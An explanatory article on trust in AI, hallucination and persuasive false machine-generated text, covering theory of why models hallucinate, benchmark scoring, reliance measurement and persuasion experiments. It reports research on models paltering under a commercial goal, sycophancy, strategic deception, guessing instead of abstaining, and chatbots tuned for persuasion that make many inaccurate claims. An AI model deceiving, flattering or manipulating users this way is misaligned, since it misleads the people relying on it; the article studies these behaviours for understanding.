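# Trust in AI and safeguards against persuasive false machine-generated text

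## What do trust in AI and persuasive false text mean?

Trust in AI is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when they have something to lose by being wrong. Trust has become a pressing question because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent, confident prose on almost any subject, even when the content is false. Some false answers are guesses, and others exist because a person told the model to mislead. Readers can err by believing a false answer or by rejecting a true one.

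### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for each possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such models in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model a huge amount of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjust its internal numbers when its predictions are wrong. This produces a "base model", which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers people by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others.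 For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. For other tasks, it often depends on which reply people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a reply that is wrong.

A chatbot contains more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT, in the same report's example, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Most such systems also have a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the user's question, usually where the user can't see them. The prompt can set a tone, supply facts or assign a goal.

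### Guesses and instructed falsehoods

In an invented example, a homeowner lives where January nights reach −18 °C and asks a shop's chatbot whether a heat pump called the Marlow 40 will keep the house warm. The manufacturer rates the pump down to −10 °C, so the correct answer is no.

Suppose the chatbot replies that the Marlow 40 works down to −25 °C. If the model had no data on the pump and generated a likely-looking number, the reply is a hallucination, which is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact without being told to mislead. If the shop's system prompt instructs the model to give every customer that figure, the same reply is disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads to deceive.

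Or the model might reply that the Marlow 40 carries a five-year warranty, that nine in ten owners would buy it again, and that it keeps heating well below freezing. Each claim is true, since −10 °C is well below freezing, but the homeowner still buys the wrong pump. Misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements is called paltering. A model without the data could also have replied "I don't know", which researchers call an abstention.

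Real hallucinations look much like the invented one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They then asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave the wrong title and the wrong year. They attribute hallucinations to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They also mention a rival definition, under which a hallucination is any output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. A lucky guess would count as a hallucination under that definition, although it would not mislead anyone about the facts.

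*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how people have used or could use these models to mislead others deliberately. The uses include writing fake news articles, rewording a false claim so that detection software misses it, tailoring one story to different audiences, translating it, and simulating commenters who appear to agree with it. The paper uses "misinformation" for false or misleading content regardless of intent, so the term also covers hallucinations.

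A reader usually cannot tell from the text why a model made a false statement. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot claiming that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and complete the sentence from familiar patterns. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe because post-training rewarded agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is easier to achieve if the user is hopeful.

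Shi and colleagues call that last possibility strategic deception. It fits neither hallucination nor disinformation, since nobody instructed the system to mislead. They apply the term only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents the user's false belief as helpful to that objective, and selects the output for that reason. Identical false statements can need different remedies depending on their origin. Better training signals can reduce guessing and sycophancy, whereas strategic deception calls for constraints on the system's objectives.

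### When every sentence is true

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information, and from lying by commission, which is actively stating a falsehood. A palterer actively makes true statements to mislead, so a fact-checker checking each clause of the heat pump reply will find nothing to correct.

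Researchers have rarely tested models for statements that are true but misleading. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for models, on false and deceptive output. All 50 test for fabrication and nine test for omission. Only three touch on true but misleading statements, and none makes them its main subject.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. In each of its 160 scenarios, a model receives three favourable and three adverse facts, all stipulated to be true, and has to write a short summary to help someone make a decision. The user's message, including the order of the facts, stays the same, and only the system prompt changes. One version neutrally requests a summary. The other gives the model a role and states what the institution behind it wants, such as more enrolments, without telling the model to lie or hide anything.

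Across 12 model configurations, the institution's goal hardly affected which facts the models included. The largest net shift, in the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was about one fact in eleven summaries. The goal affected wording much more. Giannouris and colleagues scored each mention of a fact +1 if its phrasing favoured the goal, 0 if neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal, and the average rose by 0.15 to 0.30 in every configuration. They counted changes such as describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Favourable facts also tended to move towards the top of the summaries. An ordinary commercial goal was enough to produce this tilt, though the scores don't measure how far it alters a reader's decision.

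### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the vocabulary of trust comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose has much more to lose than someone who asks for a limerick. Predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust that boss with bad news.

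Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the trusting person judges it by that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do the trusting person good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

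This scheme fits a language model awkwardly, because Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to a party that people perceive as acting with volition. Lee and See (2004) adapted the scheme to machines in *Trust in Automation*. They replaced ability with performance, meaning what the machine does and how reliably; integrity with process, meaning how the machine works and whether its method suits the situation; and benevolence with purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Goodwill thus moves from the machine to the people behind it. The homeowner could learn something about the performance of the shop's chatbot by testing it on a dozen questions with known answers, but would still know nothing about its purpose, the source of the paltering.

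Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, while the 1995 definition treats it as a willingness, which is closer to an intention. Both distinguish trust from reliance, which is what a person does with the system's answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also distinguishes accepting vulnerability from acting on advice. Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may doubt a tool that their job requires them to use. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak predictor of what people will do.

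Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Lee and See give older examples of both. When the automated navigation of the ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the matter at hand. Lee and See break this down further. Calibration in their narrower sense is a match between the level of trust and the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole machine. A user who knows that a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, but believes it equally on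 capital cities and on obscure case law, has the right level and poor resolution. (Model calibration is a different thing, a property of the program: the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.)

### A user who accepts 95 percent of everything

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the user accepts 95 percent of the right ones and 95 percent of the wrong ones.

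| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User accepts | 76 | 19 | 95 |
| User rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

This user relies heavily on the chatbot and would probably report high trust in a survey. But the user is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, since 80 percent of the 95 accepted answers are right and so are 80 percent of the 5 rejected answers.

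Accepting answers at a rate that matches the chatbot's average accuracy does not help. A user who accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones accepts 64 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, handling 68 correctly. The original user handled 77 correctly, and someone who accepted everything would handle 80. Relying less on the chatbot helps only if the user rejects mainly wrong answers.

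People with high trust can still be good at telling when trust is warranted. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. This is a single, surprising result, but it fits findings that people who readily trust others are no more gullible than the rest.

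### False answers rejected, true answers kept

Suppose the user in the table sees a label, a notice that AI wrote the text, and responds by rejecting half of all answers. The number of wrong answers rejected rises from 1 to 10, so an experiment that used only wrong answers would show a tenfold improvement. But the number of right answers kept falls from 76 to 40. A factuality indicator is a cue beside each answer, such as a confidence rating or a source. If it leads the user to reject 14 of the 20 wrong answers and keep 72 of the 80 right ones, it has helped the user tell right answers from wrong ones, which the label did not. To distinguish the two safeguards, an experiment must measure both the share of false answers that people reject and the share of true answers that they keep.

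*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation left people with fewer false beliefs but more scepticism. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rate true news as much more accurate than false news, by about 1.1 standard deviations. They are also slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. So people already lean slightly towards doubt, at least when researchers ask them to judge news, and a warning that only adds doubt pushes them further that way.

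Adding the two numbers together brings back the problem, because when most of the advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise the total. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers report a sum or a ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance, and the paper warns against reading the overall gain as an improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

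Some experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, explains why this helps. A person who already had the right answer and then accepts the same answer from an AI has shown no judgement about the AI. Disagreements are the informative cases, because they show how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right reject wrong advice. Eight of the studies reported simple agreement rates, which cannot separate these cases.

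Even studies that report both numbers can mislead. Philip Higham, of the University of Southampton, argues that comparing average ratings of true and false items can make an intervention appear to sharpen judgement when it has only moved the threshold for belief. Suppose true answers feel, on average, one standard deviation more believable than false ones, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. A lax reader who accepts 95 percent of the false answers will accept 99.6 percent of the true ones, a gap of under 5 points. If an intervention frightens that reader into a stricter threshold, acceptance might fall to 31 percent of the false answers and 69 percent of the true. The gap would grow to 38 points, although the reader's ability to tell true from false had not changed.

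Higham recommends measures from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to say yes. One such measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The reader in the example scores 0.76 both before and after the fright. If a study reports only acceptance rates, the safest evidence of better judgement is a rise in one of the two numbers while the other stays the same.

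*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people on games and videos that teach manipulation tricks in advance. It found that these safeguards helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, and it found no general increase in disbelief.

All of these measures require someone to know which answers are true. That is usually possible for a drug dose or a court citation. But the personal and moral advice that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* studies may have no single correct answer, in which case neither number has a definite value.

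## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Pretraining adjusts a model to give a high probability to the kind of text people write, without labels showing which statements are true. As Kalai and colleagues point out, this works well for spelling and closing brackets, which follow patterns that recur across the data, but not for birthdays, which follow no pattern. Software can learn to sort pet photos into cats and dogs, but if each photo were labeled with the pet's birthday instead, even an excellent algorithm would keep getting new photos wrong.

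*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls a fact arbitrary when nothing else in the training data determines whether it is true. It contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule even if nobody ever wrote that comparison down. No rule gives the release year of *The Shining*, an example from *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), so a model has to learn it through repetition.

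A program can be good at predicting text and still produce falsehoods when it generates text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well. If the same program generates such sentences on its own, nearly all of them will be false.

### Facts that appear only once

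How often should this happen? Take a toy training set of ten statements about birthdays: four give Ann's, three give Bob's, and Cy, Di and Ed get one each. To estimate the chance that the next statement concerns someone new, statisticians use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They take the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once, here 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. Items seen once only just made it into the sample, so their number is a guide to how many did not. (Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large samples.)

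A model that predicts this kind of text well must therefore put about 30 percent of its probability on birthday statements it has never seen. It has no information about which of 365 dates is a new person's birthday, so it spreads that probability over all of them, and 364 out of 365 are wrong. About 30 percent of the birthday statements it generates will be false.

Kalai and Vempala turn this reasoning into a lower bound, which holds for at least 99 percent of the training sets one might draw:

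> hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the share is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n. Calibration in this formula means that a model generates information about as often, on average, as it occurs in real text. For example, statements that the model generates with a probability of one in a million each should also average one in a million in the text it learned from. Pretraining pushes models towards this match. If a model gave unseen statements too little probability overall, scaling that probability up would improve its predictions, so further training would tend to raise it.

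The proof rests on four main assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- Everything in the training data is true.
- False statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is as likely as any other to be true. Kalai and Vempala call this regularity, and they also prove versions that relax it.

It also treats the world as unchanging and the documents as independent draws from it, and the model writes without a prompt.

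Suppose that 10 million documents each report one lunch, that half of these lunches appear in no other document, and that there are a million possible false lunches for every true one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.0022, so at least 49.7 percent of the lunches it generates are false.

This version of the formula does not work for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third correction is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound falls below zero. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues adds prompts, allows "I don't know" as a valid reply, and fixes this problem by reducing the correction to 2/364, though the last term becomes (35 + 6 ln n)/√n. With a billion training statements, a fifth of which are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model errs at least 18.9 percent of the time.

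More data won't necessarily solve the problem, because in many kinds of data a roughly constant fraction of items appears only once however large the collection grows, and developers also remove duplicates from their training text. However, the lower bound on the error rate can't be made much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that memorises its training facts, mixes in random unseen statements at the right rate, and errs no more often than the share of facts that appear only once.

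The idealised setting strengthens the result in one respect, since false statements in the training data would presumably raise the error rate. But Kalai and Vempala concede that real text might also lower it, for example because documents contain several related facts. The regularity assumption also fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model can learn their habits. *Innovation* (2026) shows that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in experiments and found that the general pattern held, but the coefficients varied a lot with the model and the data. So the theory is better at explaining which kinds of fact models will get wrong than at predicting a particular model's error rate.

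### Errors on facts that appear often

Invented references don't fit the theory so well. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make titles up. Yet chatbots have done so, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 in 2023 after they submitted invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suspect the cause is limited capacity, because a model's internal numbers have to store a great deal besides titles. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops that idea. It assumes that the set of facts is finite and that the model treats everything it hasn't seen as false, so in principle the model could avoid errors by memorising the facts. If the facts are sparse and random, a model with limited memory will still accept many falsehoods as facts.

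Kalai and colleagues (2025) use one inequality to cover these causes. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and a statement counts as valid if the language model gives it a probability above a threshold. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus corrections like those above. The birthday example shows where the factor of two comes from. If 20 percent of true birthday statements never appeared in training, the model gives them too little probability to pass the threshold. It therefore misclassifies 20 percent of the true half, or 10 percent of the whole test. Doubling that gives a minimum error rate of about 20 percent when the model writes, before the corrections.

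Anything that makes the sorting hard will therefore cause false output. One cause is a model too crude for the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind" and is wrong half the time. A recent example is counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

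### When a guess pays

A base model is unlikely to reply "I don't know", because people rarely start a sentence and then write that they don't know how it ends. Post-training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to because of how developers score their models. The next section covers the separate effects of training on human approval.

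Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This average is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for a random birthday guess | Average score at a 60 percent chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
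| 0 | 0% | 0.003 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.6 |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing someone's birthday scores better on average than not answering, even though the guess has only a one-in-365 chance of being right. A specific guess also scores better than a vague one, because "September 30" might earn the point, while "sometime in autumn" earns nothing even if it is true. This helps explain why language models' guesses sound so sure.

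Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its grading scale may still favour a reply with some false content over an abstention. They propose keeping the popular benchmarks and writing the penalty into the instructions, as some exams have done, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. A model could then adjust its threshold to the question. (Their paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

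They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. Any penalty above about 0.04 reverses the ranking, because o4-mini gave two more right answers but 49 more wrong ones.

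The threshold rule is simple algebra, so there is little to dispute. The claim that scoreboards cause the guessing is less certain. It depends on how much developers tune their models to benchmarks, and comparing two models that differ in many ways can't establish the cause.

### Error rates in late 2026

Both of those models date from 2025. A better source for current models is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses L = 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tool, and are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues separately define a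 hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rest of those questions are ones where it abstained or answered partly correctly.

When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13, mainly by getting more answers right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on the same version of the test. In October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads this version with 79 percent right and a net score of 67, so it got about 12 percent wrong.

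The published scores imply the following breakdown, in rounded percentages:

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 |

Wrong answers have become much rarer, but in the Claude models this came from getting more questions right, not from abstaining more. When Claude Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Some of that may be reasonable, because with L = 1 a model should answer whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and some of those answers will be wrong. Anthropic reports a similar pattern for its Mythos 5.1 model, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on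 questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gets more of these questions right but also more wrong, and its net score is slightly lower.

Models in a leading family can abstain often. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have hallucination rates of 4 percent on version 1.1 of the benchmark, meaning they abstained or gave a partly correct answer on 96 percent of the questions they didn't answer correctly. The next lowest rate, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't indicate how much a model knows. Kalai and colleagues note that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out how far to rely on that knowledge.

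At least one prominent leaderboard now rewards models for abstaining instead of answering wrongly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to a low hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of change, but the formula can lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. For example, if a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions turns one abstention into a right answer, it gains 0.10 index points for accuracy but loses 0.14 because its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20. The net score avoids this problem by subtracting wrong answers from right ones.

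### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) offers a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating. The proof numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the output of every model up to that number, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same argument to conclude that models free of hallucination are "mathematically impossible".

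The proof is valid, but a user can learn very little from it. It defines the correct answers specifically to make the models fail, and gives no reason to think that real questions have answers like that. A model can also fail on infinitely many questions that come up very rarely. If question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, then questions 21 onwards together come up about once in every million questions asked. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that with enough good data and suitable algorithms, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes.

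A more basic objection is that the proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects this way of counting, though it defends inevitability on other grounds. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers what it can from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense of the one-off-facts bound, so it does not contradict that result. Kalai and Vempala had warned in 2023 against reading their theorem as a proof of inevitability. The theorem applies to models that still match the text they learned from, and post-training can make a model stop matching it.

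This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but abstention has a price.

 

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, so the trade-off is between avoiding errors and answering a useful range of questions. On the first AA-Omniscience leaderboard, a program that declined all 6,000 questions would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36. A model that must always answer will inevitably state falsehoods. If it may decline, its error rate depends on how many questions its developer is willing to leave unanswered and how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

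### Errors that come from the source

Abstention helps only when a model has some sign that it might be wrong, and it may have none if it learned the error from its training text. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which models repeat familiar human misconceptions, as evidence that wrong answers are not always random guesses. A model that predicts text well will give a high probability to a misconception repeated on thousands of web pages, just as it does to a well-known truth. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced some of these errors, including common conspiracy theories. Training text also goes out of date, so a model may repeat something that is no longer true.

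Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations but introduces other errors. Suppose the heat pump chatbot looks up the Marlow 40 and finds a dealer's page that wrongly says −25 °C. If it repeats the figure, it makes what researchers call a factuality error, because the answer is false even though it matches the source. If the page correctly says −10 °C and the chatbot still answers −25 °C, it makes a faithfulness error. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why faithfulness errors must occur, because software can compare the answer with the page before the customer sees it. That comparison would not catch the dealer's mistake. When a search finds nothing useful, the model still scores better by guessing if wrong answers aren't penalised.

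Tougher scoring would not stop a chatbot from repeating the dealer's mistake either. With L = 3, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 75 percent, and a chatbot that has just read −25 °C on a dealer's page may estimate that chance at 95 percent.

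## What makes machine-written arguments persuasive?

Much of the evidence on what makes people believe a chatbot comes from politics, where researchers can measure a person's opinion before and after a chatbot argues with them for a few minutes. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 political issues and involved 42,357 people, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants.

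The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final rating of people who had such a conversation and that of a control group who did not. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating ended up 10 points closer to the chatbot's side, not that 10 people in 100 switched sides.

Some of the persuasive effect comes from back-and-forth conversation. GPT-4o moved people by 8.8 points when they talked with it, compared with 6.1 points when they only read a 200-word message it had written.

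### Training and prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues changed several features of the chatbots, which they call levers, and estimated what each one added.

| Lever | Added effect (points) |
|---|---:|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 (different post-training) | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, developers' own models | 0.6 |
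| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.3 (within chance) |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this raised the effect from 5.7 to 8.6 points, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The largest gain they report from post-training is 51 percent. So a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot without access to a leading model. The reward model helped much less with models that developers had already post-trained heavily, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the selection to make much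 difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompting strategies. The plainest prompt, to be as persuasive as possible, had an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the model to present facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, the 27 percent gain reported in the paper's abstract. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views, did worse than the plain prompt, though both have a good reputation among campaigners. The reason may be how these models carried out the strategies, or how people react to empathy from a machine, rather than a weakness in the strategies themselves.

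Personalisation made the models little more persuasive. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in the later experiments also details such as age, education and party. The gain never exceeded one point. This is some reassurance to anyone worried about political microtargeting, but the comparison is narrow, because a chatbot without these details can still respond to the objections a user types.

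### Information density

The methods that increased persuasion also increased information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

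Density accounted for 44 percent of the variability in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions, and for 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers. These percentages describe differences between conditions (combinations of model, prompt and training). They don't explain why one participant changed their mind and another in the same condition did not.

They also do not establish that the claims themselves persuaded people. Each model received its prompt at random, so the facts prompt did cause both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But a prompt that asks for evidence may also make replies longer, more orderly or more confident, and any of these could explain part of the extra persuasion. The correlation between density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 0.99, so even its strength is quite uncertain.

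Later experiments came closer to a direct test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. The AI was still 4.6 points more persuasive. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions, these debaters made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation but were only one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

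The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points, and their enjoyment dropped by about half as much.

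This restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it shows that volume matters but doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. A statistical comparison suggests that the number of claims matters more than length, since persuasion tracked it more closely than the number of words. It is still unclear why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or readers might take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, which could persuade them without their weighing any single claim.

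### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments on a scale of 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to lower the share of their claims that were accurate. Under the facts prompt, 62 percent of claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56 and 70 percent in one experiment. The March GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the August version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on earlier persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness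 about the same.

False claims may persuade better than true ones because a model can invent whatever suits its case. False claims may instead be a by-product of making many claims. A model asked for 25 specific facts will use up the well-documented ones and move on to obscure ones, where models guess most. The experiments did not test that mechanism, but the results somewhat favour the second explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary facts prompt. This second test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

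Even if the false claims are only a by-product, people still read them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one.

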